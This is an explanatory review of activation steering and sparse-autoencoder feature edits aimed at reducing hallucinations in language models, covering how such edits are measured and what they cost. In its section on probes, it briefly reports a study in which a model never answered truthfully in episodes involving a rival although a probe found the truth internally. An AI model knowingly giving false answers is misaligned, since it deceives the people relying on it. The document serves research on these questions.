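A direction that makes answers more accurate can make a model handle supplied text less well. *Two Birds with One Stone* (Wang, Li and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) describes SPACE, a method intended to avoid this. SPACE trains probes for factuality on TruthfulQA and for faithfulness on PDTB, a test of whether a model understands how events in a text relate to each other. It keeps only the heads that rank highly for both. It then clusters similar activations and computes a direction from examples outside the overlap of the two sets of clusters towards examples inside it. The edit has the same form as Li and colleagues' edit.

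The table gives the combined TruthfulQA score and the overall PDTB score. ITI stands for Inference-Time Intervention.

| Model | TruthfulQA: no edit | ITI | SPACE | PDTB: no edit | ITI | SPACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 59.5 | 62.9 | 71.9 | 15.1 | 15.7 | 23.0 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 54.8 | 56.2 | 75.8 | 26.5 | 17.3 | 44.6 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 57.6 | 59.9 | 67.1 | 17.4 | 14.8 | 26.1 |

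SPACE improved both scores in all three models. ITI gained only one to three points on TruthfulQA and lowered the PDTB score in two of the models. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because Wang and colleagues took some figures from earlier publications and produced others themselves. PDTB is also an indirect measure of faithfulness, since it doesn't count unsupported claims in a summary or an answer.

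Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that the regions for factuality and faithfulness must overlap. However, they assume that any point between a factual activation and a faithful one lies in both regions, which presupposes an overlap. The evidence for SPACE is therefore its test results.

Other researchers have adapted the edit to each input. *IDEEA* (2026) describes a method that compares the current activation with clusters of recorded ones and uses the comparison to choose the direction. Across six open models, the method raised the combined TruthfulQA score about twice as much as the strongest alternative did. But editing an early layer changes what later layers receive, so clusters recorded from the unedited model may no longer fit the later layers' activations.

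The strength of the steering can also vary. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) uses an engineering technique in which a controller measures how far a system is from its target and bases the next correction on that distance. With Llama 3 8B, this raised the combined score by about 17% while more than 96% of answers remained informative.

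*Steering When Necessary* (2025) presents a method that determines whether to edit each answer and how strongly. In Llama 2 7B Chat, larger pushes and more edited attention heads still made the answers more truthful but less informative. Adapting the edit to the input allowed stronger pushes but didn't remove the trade-off Li and colleagues had found.

### Prompt tokens, generated tokens and the cache

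Two experiments can add the same direction at the same layer and strength and still make different edits if they add it at different tokens. This is because a model does not reprocess the whole text each time it generates a token.

The model first processes the entire prompt in one pass, computing a key and a value for every token at each layer. Later tokens use the key to determine how much attention to give that token, and the value is the information they receive from it. The software stores these keys and values in a cache. When the model writes an answer, it processes only the newest token at each step and reads the keys and values of earlier tokens from the cache.

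Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the edit takes place halfway up the stack of layers. Huang distinguishes three places to apply it:

- **The last prompt token.** The model predicts the first token of its answer from this activation, so the edit could change "Sydney" to "Canberra". The layers above the edit also compute this token's keys and values from the changed activation, and later tokens can attend to them. The stored keys and values for the rest of the question stay the same.
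- **Every prompt token.** This also changes the stored keys and values of the question itself in the layers above the edit. Every token of the answer then draws on an altered version of the question, even if the program makes no further edits.
- **Each generated token.** The cache keeps the original question, and each new token gets its own push. If the edits start only with the first generated token, they come too late to change a one-word answer, because the model has already chosen it. Li and colleagues avoided this by editing every prediction, including the first.

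The effects of repeated edits can build up over a long answer. Editing the activations at one token alters the keys and values cached for it, and later tokens attend to these while also being edited themselves. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) identifies this build-up as a cause of unstable results. It proposes instead to change the stored keys and values once, after the model has processed the prompt, and leave the rest of the computation alone.

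The effect of a single edit may not last through the whole response. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) pushed the last prompt activation of Qwen3-1.7B towards refusal on questions the model would have answered wrongly. A strong enough push in a late layer made every response open like a refusal, but only about a third became refusals. In the rest, the model went back to answering the question.

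Kazei got the same one-in-three rate without editing any activations, by making the model start its answer with the opening words of a refusal. The edit was made near the top of the stack, which may explain the match. Few or no later layers are left to store the edit's effects in the cache, so it influences the rest of the answer mainly through the first word.

### Why a good probe can be a poor steering direction

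In Li and colleagues' results, steering with the probe weights raised the combined score by 4 points, while steering with the difference of means raised it by 12. The probe's smaller gain is surprising at first, because a probe is trained to find the direction that best separates true answers from false ones.

In the two-entry example, truthful and false answers differ by 0.8 in the first entry and 0.6 in the second. Suppose the first entry also varies with something irrelevant, such as answer length, and has a standard deviation of 2 within each group, while the second has a standard deviation of only 0.5. The gap between the groups is then 0.4 standard deviations in the first entry and 1.2 in the second, so a good probe relies almost entirely on the second. If the two entries vary independently, the best linear probe points along about (0.08, 1.00). A push in that direction barely changes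 the first entry, where truthful and false answers differ most, and it moves the activation only about two-thirds as far along v as a push of the same size along v itself.

Sadeghi and Becker tested this on real activations with a series of directions, from a probe of this kind to the plain difference of means. To compare them fairly, they adjusted each edit until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. For truthfulness, they measured how much each edit raised the probability of a true TruthfulQA answer relative to the most likely false one.

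The best probes for truthfulness and sentiment scored a positive held-out example above a negative one 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the difference of means. But for truthfulness, steering with the best probe's direction had only 21–64% of the effect of steering with the difference of means. For sentiment, the two directions worked about equally well, and a direction between them worked better, though much of that advantage came from using different kinds of text for probing and steering. Sadeghi and Becker advise against reusing a probe's direction for steering without checking its effect.

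The model may also not use the information at all. A probe can detect anything that correlates with truth, including by-products of the computation that don't affect the answer. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports three tests of removing directions associated with a model changing its answer. The weakest probe scored 0.632, significantly better than chance, but removing its direction had no effect. Removing the direction of a probe that scored 0.710 also had no effect. Removing the direction of the strongest probe, which scored 0.778, made the model change its answer 4.8 percentage points less often.

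Steering a model slightly along a probe's direction can fail to make its answers truthful, even when the probe identifies the truth perfectly. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe identified the truth without error in a model that never answered truthfully in episodes involving a rival. Adding small amounts of the probe's direction to the activations produced no truthful answers in 1,000 such episodes at any tested strength. Larger amounts might have had an effect.

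*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that steering along a truth direction, computed as a difference of means, switched a model's verdict between true and false in almost all cases, except with Qwen. The model only had to label a given statement, so this result does not show that the same steering would help it recall a fact and state it in an answer, which requires more.

### Which controls separate a real effect from a disturbance

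Any large enough push will change some answers, some of them for the better, so the standard control is to push by the same amount in a random direction. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the random direction raised the combined score by only 0.7 points, against 11.8 for the difference of means. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the random push changed the model's predictions for ordinary text less than a tenth as much as the difference of means did. Sadeghi and Becker solve this by comparing pushes that disturb the model equally.

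A steering experiment also needs several random directions, not just one, to show how much the result varies by chance. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models plan stories, a random direction lowered the measured behaviour by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another.

The direction may track the form of a sentence rather than its truth. For example, if most of the false examples contain the word "not", a probe may simply detect that word. To test for this, researchers can add matched statements in which negation reverses the label, such as "Canberra is not the capital of Australia", which is false, and "Sydney is not the capital of Australia", which is true. Huang also recommends paraphrases that keep the fact and change the wording. Researchers can check the edit itself by reversing its sign, which should make answers less truthful if the direction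 controls truthfulness. This check needs care, because an edit that damages the model will also make its answers worse.

Sadeghi and Becker used the random control to test how steering towards "unknown" affects different kinds of error. They asked three models 4,000 PopQA questions, allowing "I don't know" as an answer, and drew one greedy answer and five random samples for each question. An error counted as confident if at least four of the samples repeated it and as uncertain if at most two did, provided that no sample was right. They built the direction from the difference between questions with and without a correct answer among the six answers. The models abstained on most of the questions without one, so the direction mainly separates questions a model would decline from those it would answer correctly.

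The table shows how many percentage points each edit added to the share of abstentions.

| Questions and direction | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors, "unknown" | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Uncertain errors, random | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| Confident errors, "unknown" | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Right answers, "unknown" | 7 | 3 | 1 |

Adding the direction clearly did more than adding a random one with an equal side effect, but it left most of the confident errors in place. Sadeghi and Becker also used a probe to decide which questions to edit and the difference of means to make the edit. In Llama, this reduced the loss of right answers from 7 points to 2 and kept 65% of the gain on uncertain errors. So a probe can help decide when to steer even if it is a poor steering direction.

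The edit rarely produced a right answer. Some errors looked recoverable because at least one of the five samples was correct. The edit corrected 11% of these errors in Llama and 3% each in Qwen and Gemma, while the random direction corrected 6% in Llama, 6% in Qwen and 9% in Gemma. These rates are imprecise because there were only 33 to 71 such questions per model. Sadeghi and Becker think the corrections came from small pushes on nearly tied answers, not from the edit retrieving the fact.

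## What happens when a single internal feature is suppressed or amplified?

A difference of means combines everything that distinguishes the true examples from the false ones. A sparse autoencoder allows finer edits. It is a second network that breaks an activation into a small number of reusable parts, called features, many of which have recognisable meanings. A program can then turn one feature up or down without changing the others.

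Amplifying a feature that is active when a name is unfamiliar might make a model answer "I don't know" instead of inventing a birthplace. Zeroing a feature that makes a particular wrong answer more likely might remove the error. Researchers have tested the first idea in some detail and the second much less.

### How a sparse autoencoder takes an activation apart

The autoencoder processes an activation in three steps:

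1. **Encode.** It multiplies the activation by a matrix of weights, which gives one reading for every feature in its dictionary. The dictionary has many more features than the activation has entries. For Gemma 2 9B, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, used a dictionary of 131,072 features for activations with 3,584 entries.
2. **Keep few entries active.** It sets every reading below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. In that dictionary, about 30 features stay active for a typical token.
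3. **Decode.** It multiplies each remaining reading by the feature's direction and adds up the results.

The output is an approximate copy of the activation:

ĥ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Here a₁ is the activity of feature 1, d₁ is its direction, and b is a constant list of numbers. During training, the autoencoder adjusts its weights to make this quantity small:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of active features)

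The difference h − ĥ is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation missing from the copy. The second term adds a penalty of λ for each active feature, so a higher λ leads to fewer active features and usually a larger error. Training doesn't assign meanings to the features, so researchers work them out afterwards by looking at the texts on which each feature is active.

Suppose an activation has two entries, h = (0.9, 1.0), and a dictionary has three features with directions (0.8, 0.6), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The constant b is zero, the readings are 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2, and the threshold is 0.4. The third reading is below the threshold, so it becomes zero, and the decoder returns 1.0 × (0.8, 0.6) + 0.5 × (0, 1) = (0.8, 1.1). The reconstruction error, h minus this output, is (0.1, −0.1).

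### Three ways to edit a feature

A program can edit a feature with activity a and direction d in the following ways. The numbers show each edit applied to the first feature in the example.

- **Set it to zero:** h′ = h − ad. This gives (0.1, 0.4). The edit does nothing on inputs where the feature is already inactive.
- **Fix it at a value c:** h′ = h + (c − a)d. With c = 3, this gives (2.5, 2.2). The size of the push depends on how active the feature was.
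- **Add its direction:** h′ = h + αd. With α = 2, this also gives (2.5, 2.2), but the push stays the same for every input. It is ordinary activation steering with a direction taken from the dictionary.

All three formulas start from the original activation, so they keep the reconstruction error. A program could instead pass on the edited copy, which is (0, 0.5) with the first feature at zero, whereas the edit above gave (0.1, 0.4). Passing on the copy changes the model's computation even when no feature is edited, so a researcher who does this needs a comparison run with the unedited copy.

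Keeping the error also has a drawback. If some of the information behind a behaviour is in the error or in other features, that part remains in the activation after the program sets the chosen feature to zero.

### Finding features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that indicate whether a model can recall facts about the person or thing in a question. The paper appeared at ICLR 2025, and most later work on single features and hallucination cites it.

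The researchers took about 34,700 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked Gemma 2 models to complete facts about them, such as a film's director or a player's birthplace. They labelled an entity as known if a model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest. They acknowledge that some labels will be wrong, since a model can correctly guess a fact about an unfamiliar city or miss the tested facts about a familiar one.

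Next, they recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name and counted how often each feature was active. A feature's separation score for known entities is the share of known names that activate it minus the share of unknown names that do. A feature active on 70% of known names and 10% of unknown ones would score 0.6. The score for unknown entities reverses the subtraction.

A feature that separates known from unknown songs might be specific to songs. To find more general features, Ferrando and colleagues ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four types of entity and chose those that ranked highest. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of tokens in random text. The best features were in the middle layers.

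In Gemma 2 2B, the search found one feature for known entities and one for unknown ones. The known-entity feature is active on "LeBron James", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". The unknown-entity feature is active on "Wilson Brown", "20 Angry Men", "Turquoise Submarine" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

Ferrando and colleagues then tested the features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity feature was active on 53% of the titles and the known-entity feature on 6%. The unknown-entity feature was active more often, as expected, but it missed almost half of the new songs.

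In a large sample of web text, Ferrando and colleagues found almost no correlation between the features' activity and the probability the model had given to the token. This suggests that the features don't simply track how predictable a familiar name is, as "Submarine" is after "Yellow" in a sentence about the Beatles. Tokens that activated the unknown-entity feature did, however, tend to be less probable.

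### Forcing the model to abstain or invent

The developers of these autoencoders trained them on the base version of Gemma 2 2B, which only continues text. Ferrando and colleagues tested the features in the chat version, which Google had trained further to answer questions and to decline some that it can't answer. They asked 100 questions about unknown entities and added a feature's direction to the activations at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. They used a steering strength between 400 and 550, so the added vector was about twice as long as the activation.

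Adding the unknown-entity direction made the chat model decline almost every question. Adding the known-entity direction made it decline slightly fewer. The unedited model declined a question about Wilson Brown, an invented player, but with the known-entity direction added, it made up an answer.

To test suppression, Ferrando and colleagues changed the model's weights so that no layer could write to the unknown-entity direction. This edit affects every layer and token, so it is much more drastic than setting the feature to zero at one place. After the edit, the model declined to answer far less often. Since all the questions were about unknown entities, most of the additional answers were presumably wrong, so reducing hallucinations would mean amplifying this feature instead.

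The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, adding the known-entity direction didn't lower the number of abstentions.

In one example, Gemma 2 2B was asked where a player called Leo Barnhorst was born, using 13 different edit strengths. Without the edit, it answered "Berlin, Germany". At strengths of 200, 300 and 400, it declined to answer. At 500 it described him as a professional soccer player, although the data set contains only basketball players, and at 600 it declined again. From 700 upwards, most replies began with stray characters, and several changed his name to Barnhart. A stronger edit therefore doesn't always make the model more likely to abstain, and the useful range of strengths may be narrow.

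The test also provides little evidence on whether the change makes the model decline questions it could answer, because all 100 questions were about unknown entities. In another example, adding the unknown-entity direction made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player.

### From a familiar name to a false answer

Ferrando and colleagues also studied how the features might affect recall. In Gemma 2 2B, some attention heads in later layers carry facts from the name to the end of the question. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one such head promoted words including "Clippers" and "Raptors". These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones.

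Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced attention to the name, even when the model knew the entity, and adding the known-entity direction increased it. Ferrando and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10 randomly chosen features. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity feature raised attention significantly more than all 10 of them, and the unknown-entity feature lowered it significantly more than nine. In Gemma 2 9B, the top unknown-entity feature lowered attention significantly more than one of the 10, but not the other nine. Where the effect is strong, adding the unknown-entity direction may make it harder for the model to retrieve facts it has learned, as well as encouraging it to abstain.

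Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reported a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, the researchers found circuits, or groups of connected features, that make the model decline questions by default. When a question concerns something the model has learned, other features inhibit this default and the model answers.

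Maxim AI's *Tracing the Thoughts of Claude* reproduces an Anthropic figure in which Claude answers a question about Michael Jordan because a "known answer" feature inhibits the default refusal. Claude declines a question about Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't recognise.

In this account, a hallucination can occur when a name is familiar to the model but the model lacks the particular fact. The familiar name switches off the refusal, so the model produces an answer anyway. A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy as an example of a name that might be familiar enough to cause this.

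If the account is right, the most troublesome questions are about entities for which a model has learned some facts but not others. Ferrando and colleagues discarded most of these cases when they labelled their data. A feature that responds to familiar names would probably be active for Michael Jordan whether the question was about his team or his first teacher's name, so it can't indicate which of the two facts the model has learned.

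A different search by Ferrando and colleagues addressed this problem more directly. They compared right and wrong answers from Gemma 2B, an older chat model, excluding questions it declined to answer. Measured just before the answer began, the best feature separated wrong answers from right ones with a score of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The feature is also active on ordinary text about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation". It gives some warning of an error on a familiar subject, but at this accuracy it would also flag many right answers.

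### Features tied to particular errors

Chen and colleagues looked for features that push Gemma 2 9B towards specific wrong answers. In each layer, they measured the squared distance between the features' activities and their average on factual answers, and compared this distance for hallucinated and factual answers. The gap was close to zero up to layer 22 and grew about twentyfold from layer 23 to layer 35, so they searched those layers. They interpret the increase as an abrupt transition from truth to error, but part of it could occur because activations often get larger in later layers, which increases squared distances.

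For every active feature, Chen and colleagues then calculated

c = a × d · (u_wrong − u_correct)

where u_wrong and u_correct are the lists of numbers that the model uses to turn its final activation into scores for the wrong and the correct token. A positive c means that the feature raises the wrong token's score relative to the correct one. The calculation requires knowing the right answer, and it covers only the feature's direct effect on the scores, not what later layers do with it.

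A small classifier using the 100 features with the largest values separated hallucinated from factual answers on the HaluEval benchmark with a score of 0.93, compared with 0.84 for the best other method. On TriviaQA questions, which the classifier had not seen in training, it scored 0.80 and the other method scored 0.79.

Four of these features went with recognisable mistakes:

| Feature | Error in the answers that activated it most |
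|---|---|
| Layer 27, no. 9659 | Gives the year 1993 regardless of the right year |
| Layer 28, no. 87984 | Shifts a number, for example by four years |
| Layer 23, no. 71479 | Confuses people in one field, such as Tesla and Edison |
| Layer 24, no. 35793 | Substitutes another famous person, such as Rowling for Tolkien or Gates for Jobs |

For three of the four features, the ten answers on which the feature was most active were all hallucinations. For the Tesla and Edison feature, nine of the ten were. Chen and colleagues chose the features partly for being most active on hallucinations, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. Testing the features on answers not used to choose them would give stronger evidence.

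Chen and colleagues suggest that manipulating such features could reduce hallucinations, though the main tests of HalluSAE measure detection. Suppose the token "1993" leads the correct year by 2.0 points and, by the formula for c, the feature contributes 0.8 of them. Setting the feature to zero reduces the lead to 1.2, and the model still answers "1993". If the feature contributed 2.5 points, the correct year would overtake "1993", but a third year could still score higher than both. Suppressing a feature therefore corrects an answer only if the correct token was already close behind the wrong one.

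### Tracking a property, forcing a behaviour and ordinary use

A feature can track unfamiliar names without affecting the model's answer. Amplifying a feature can also force the model to abstain, even if something else normally makes it abstain.

To test whether a feature tracks a property, a researcher compares the feature's activity on inputs with and without that property. To test whether the feature can force a behaviour, the researcher amplifies or suppresses it and watches the output. Neither result establishes that the model ordinarily uses the feature. To test that, the researcher has to set the feature to values it takes on ordinary inputs and check whether the behaviour follows.

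The distinction matters most for large changes to an activation. An activation shifted by twice its own length may be unlike any that the model computes from real text. Later layers still turn it into words, but they may use computations that ordinary differences between familiar and unfamiliar names never trigger.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, applied all three tests to Ferrando and colleagues' two features in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Both features passed the tracking test. On 800 entities that Ferrando and colleagues had set aside, the known-entity feature ranked a random known name above a random unknown one about 87% of the time, and the unknown-entity feature ranked the unknown name higher about 75% of the time.

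When Che and Li added the unknown-entity direction at a strength of 400, abstentions on 400 questions about unknown entities rose from 132 to 316, with increases for players, films, cities and songs. The edit turned 197 answers into abstentions and 13 abstentions into answers.

The size of the effect depended on how Che and Li counted abstentions. Ferrando and colleagues had searched for typical refusal phrases, and by that rule the number of abstentions rises from 130 to 369. Che and Li instead had a language model check whether the response gave any substantive answer. This method was about 94% accurate when compared with human labels for 574 responses, with abstentions and other responses weighted equally. The stricter count removes 53 of the apparent abstentions, but the effect is still large.

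### Inside and outside the natural range

Adding one unit of the unknown-entity direction raises the feature's measured value by only about 0.28, because an autoencoder uses one set of weights to measure a feature and another to write it. Adding the direction at a strength of 400 therefore raises the measured value by about 113.

On ordinary questions, the feature never gets near the value that the published steering reaches. Che and Li measured the feature at the last token of the name in 400 new questions about unknown entities and found a median of 4.8 and a maximum of 31.7. They then set it to a high but natural value and, separately, to the value that the published steering reaches.

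| Reading at the last token of the name | Questions declined (of 400) |
|---|---|
| Unedited, median 4.8 | 148 |
| Set to 15.5, inside the natural range | 154 |
| Set to 117.8, far outside it | 196 |

Setting the feature to a value within its natural range changed abstention by 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2), which could easily be chance. Setting it to an extreme value beyond that range had a clear effect, raising abstention by 12 points. Both tests used the same prompt, token and feature.

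Even the extreme value had a much smaller effect than the 46 points in the earlier test, although both edits brought the feature to about the same level at the name. The published steering also edits the tokens after the name, up to the end of the prompt. The two tests used different questions, but from the same pool, so the additional tokens probably account for most of the difference. The model is about to answer at those tokens, so steering there may act as a general instruction to decline, with little connection to whether the name is familiar.

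Che and Li tested the known-entity feature using pairs of names for the same entity. The model answered more accurately when a question used the common name, such as *Battlefield Play4Free*, than when it used a rare one, such as *BFP4F*. The difference was 11.2 percentage points over 500 pairs. Common names also increased the feature's activation. If this increase caused the higher accuracy, copying the feature's value from the common-name question into the rare-name question should have improved the answers.

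Copying the known-entity feature's value lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. Copying the whole activation at the same place raised accuracy by 10.6 points, so the activation contained useful information that the feature did not.

Natural values can be large enough to change a model's behaviour when the edit targets the right direction. Che and Li tested this with a separately fitted direction for refusing instructions. Setting that direction to its average value on prompts the model refuses raised refusals by 29 points on 100 other prompts.

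### Exchanging values between matched questions

In their most direct test, Che and Li paired each question about a known entity with a similar one about an unknown entity. Before any intervention, Gemma declined 45 of the 148 questions about known entities and 86 of the 148 about unknown ones, a difference of 27.7 percentage points. Che and Li then swapped the feature's values between the two questions in each pair.

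Installation copies the feature's value from the unknown-entity question into the known-entity question to test whether that value is enough to produce abstention. The result is 1 if abstention rises by the whole natural difference between the two questions, and 0 if it doesn't change. Removal copies the value from the known-entity question into the unknown-entity question and measures how much of the difference disappears.

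The table shows the results, with 95% intervals in brackets. Che and Li computed the two known–unknown directions as differences of means, without an autoencoder. The last row is a positive case from grammar, a set of 147 features that help Pythia 70M, a very small model, choose between verbs such as "is" and "are".

| What Che and Li exchanged | Installation | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.34) | 0.07 (−0.12 to 0.29) |
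| Known-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 (−0.15 to 0.24) | 0.20 (0.00 to 0.39) |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 (0.12 to 0.42) | 0.61 (0.46 to 0.77) |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 (0.84 to 0.95) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) |
| Verb agreement features, Pythia 70M | 0.95 (0.92 to 0.97) | 0.95 (0.91 to 0.98) |

All the intervals for the two published features include zero. With only 148 pairs, the unknown-entity feature could still account for as much as a third of the difference, but the experiment rules out either feature accounting for most of it.

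The sizes of the edits help explain the gap between this result and the steering result. The unknown-entity feature's reading was on average 4.6 units higher in questions about unknown entities than in matched questions about known ones. The published steering raises the reading by about 25 times that difference.

The features are also only two of many. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a forum post that analyses the same model with a related technique, found features for entities spread over layers 4 to 10. If the model combines many such signals, changing one may make little difference even though the model uses it. In Che and Li's experiments, the known–unknown direction, which sums up all the differences between the two groups at one token, did better than either feature.

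In Llama, giving a known entity an unknown entity's value along that direction produced most of the natural difference in abstention, but removing the value from unknown entities hardly reduced abstention. One possible explanation is that later layers make up for the missing signal, or that copies of it exist at other tokens. The direction for refusing instructions showed a similar pattern. Setting it to zero at one layer and token lowered refusals by 5 points, while removing it from every layer and token lowered them by 45.

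Che and Li also tested whether effects pass through the feature. They made an edit in an earlier layer that changed both the feature and the behaviour, restored the feature in a later layer, and measured how much of the behaviour returned. The fraction that returned was 0.88 for the verb features, 0.26 for the Llama direction and 0.09 for the Gemma direction. They did not run this test on the two published features, so it remains partly unclear how much the model uses them.

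How a program writes a value into the model also matters. For the verb features, Che and Li compared adding the features' directions with adjusting the activation until the autoencoder's readings equaled the requested values. The second method brought the readings far closer to those values, but installation fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and the restored share from 0.88 to 0.56. Later layers receive the activation, not the autoencoder's readings, so exact readings don't guarantee that the model continues as it would have naturally.

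### Suppressing 200 features at once

If editing one feature does too little, a natural next step is to edit many. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, a 2026 study listed by the ICML conference, Vicentino edited many features in Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model trained to reason before answering. Calibration here means making the model decline questions it can't answer and answer those it can.

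The study first repeated the search for a feature that separates known from unknown entities. The best one scored 0.81 on the scale where 1 is perfect. An ordinary probe scored 0.89 and a difference of means 0.86, which Vicentino considers statistically indistinguishable. The autoencoder feature did not classify better, but it has the advantage that people can inspect it. Steering with this feature did not affect calibration.

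Vicentino then switched off the top 200 features together, about 0.3% of the dictionary. The effect was four to eight standard deviations larger than for random sets of 200 features, which would count as a success by the usual standard.

In the study, another model, Claude, judged whether the answers were correct. After the edit, wrong answers on known entities rose from 62% to 77% and right answers fell from 8% to zero. If the remaining responses were abstentions, these fell from 30% to 23%. Removing the features therefore affected the model's behaviour, but it made the model hallucinate more. A researcher who measured only how often the model declined to answer would have seen a strong and specific effect and might have called it improved calibration.

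The 8% starting accuracy is strangely low for entities labelled as known. Because it could not fall much further, the increase in wrong answers is more informative. That increase also agrees with the Gemma result, in which blocking the unknown-entity direction everywhere made the model decline to answer less often.

Suppression can also fail in the opposite way, by leaving the model able to produce the behaviour. Che and Li cite Cui and colleagues (2026), who restored a suppressed behaviour by editing other parts of the residual stream while the targeted features stayed fixed.

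### Whether forced abstention is still useful

The published steering is useful even though the model mostly abstains by other means. In Che and Li's test, it converted 197 of the 268 answers about unknown entities into abstentions. The model had failed every tested fact about these entities, so most of the withheld answers were probably wrong.

The edit would benefit a developer only if it were applied when an answer is likely to be wrong. The known-entity feature could help identify those answers, since it tracks familiarity fairly well whether or not the model uses it. Sadeghi and Becker's experiment combined a probe and a steering direction in this way. But once a program flags an answer as likely to be wrong, it can also replace the answer with "I don't know" without the edit. The edit is therefore worthwhile only if it produces a more helpful response, such as one that declines the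 doubtful part of a question and answers the rest.

Knowing whether the model uses a feature matters more when the edit has to work on new prompts. If an edit stays within the natural range and reproduces the ordinary behaviour, the model's responses to real inputs give some indication of how it will respond to new ones. They give no such indication for a push to 25 times the natural difference. The Barnhorst replies changed from a refusal to an invented soccer player between strengths of 400 and 500. A developer who relies on a push that large has to retest it for each new model, prompt format and kind of question.

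## How are the gains and the costs of a fix measured?

A fix can lower the hallucination rate by correcting answers or by withholding them, so a developer has to count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. They also need to check what else changed in the model and what resources the fix takes to prepare and run.

### Coverage and error

Three measures come straight from the counts:

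- **Coverage, C:** questions answered ÷ questions asked.
- **Error among answered questions, R_sel:** wrong answers ÷ questions answered.
- **Error per question asked, C × R_sel:** wrong answers ÷ questions asked.

If a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions and gets 200 of those answers wrong, its coverage (C) is 80%, its error rate on the questions it answered (R_sel) is 25%, and its error rate on all questions is 20%.

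Each measure can improve while the model becomes less useful. Coverage rises if the model guesses more. R_sel falls if the model answers only the easiest questions, and the error per question falls if it answers hardly any. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy to one that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. Per 100 questions, the first gives 0.05 wrong answers and about 5 right ones, while the second gives 8 wrong answers and 72 right ones. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

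Comparing methods at the same coverage removes this problem. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares two ways of ranking Qwen-7B's answers to ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Withholding the lowest-ranked fifth of the answers left an error rate of 36.9% when they were ranked by a likelihood score and 27.1% when they were ranked by the model's check of its own answer. With the error rate held at 10% instead, the model could answer 0.9% of the questions using the likelihood score and 46.3% using its own check.

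### Repairs and harms

Totals don't show what happened to individual questions. To find out, a researcher asks the same questions with and without the fix and pairs the results. Huang defines two rates for this:

- **Repair rate:** wrong answers that became right ÷ all answers that were wrong at first.
- **Harm rate:** right answers that became wrong ÷ all answers that were right at first.

Suppose a model starts with 600 right answers and 400 wrong ones. A fix that corrects 80 wrong answers and breaks 30 right ones adds 50 right answers overall, and so does one that corrects 250 and breaks 200. The second has the higher repair rate, but it also makes a third of the originally right answers wrong.

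A low harm rate alone doesn't show that a fix works. A fix that does nothing has a harm rate of zero, and so does one that makes the model decline every question, because abstentions count as neither repairs nor new errors. A full evaluation therefore also includes the shares of right and wrong answers that the fix replaced with abstentions.

### An example with 1,000 questions

The table compares two hypothetical fixes for this model. Fix A makes it abstain on 300 questions it had got wrong and 100 it had got right. Fix B corrects 80 wrong answers and makes 30 right ones wrong.

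| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Coverage | Error among answered | Error per question | Repair rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 600 | 400 | 0 | 100% | 40% | 40% | – | – |
| Fix A | 500 | 100 | 400 | 60% | 16.7% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Fix B | 650 | 350 | 0 | 100% | 35% | 35% | 20% | 5% |

Fix A leaves far fewer errors, while Fix B gives 150 more right answers. The choice depends on how much a wrong answer costs. If a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses p points, the scores are:

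- No fix: 600 − 400p
- Fix A: 500 − 100p
- Fix B: 650 − 350p

Fix A scores higher than no fix when p, the penalty for a wrong answer, exceeds 1/3, and higher than Fix B when p exceeds 0.6. Fix B scores higher than no fix at any penalty because it adds right answers and removes wrong ones. If one wrong answer cancels out ten right ones (p = 10), Fix A scores −500 and Fix B −2,850, so it would be better not to use the model at all.

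Many benchmark scores use an unstated value of p. Accuracy counts only right answers, which makes p zero and ranks Fix B first. Accuracy minus the hallucination rate makes p equal to 1 and ranks Fix A first, with 400 points to Fix B's 300. The hallucination rate alone gives no credit for right answers, so, as Zhang and colleagues point out, even withholding answers at random improves it. In the example, abstaining on a random 400 questions would leave about 360 right answers and 240 wrong ones. The share of all questions answered wrongly would fall from 40% to 24%, but 40% of the answers given would still be wrong.

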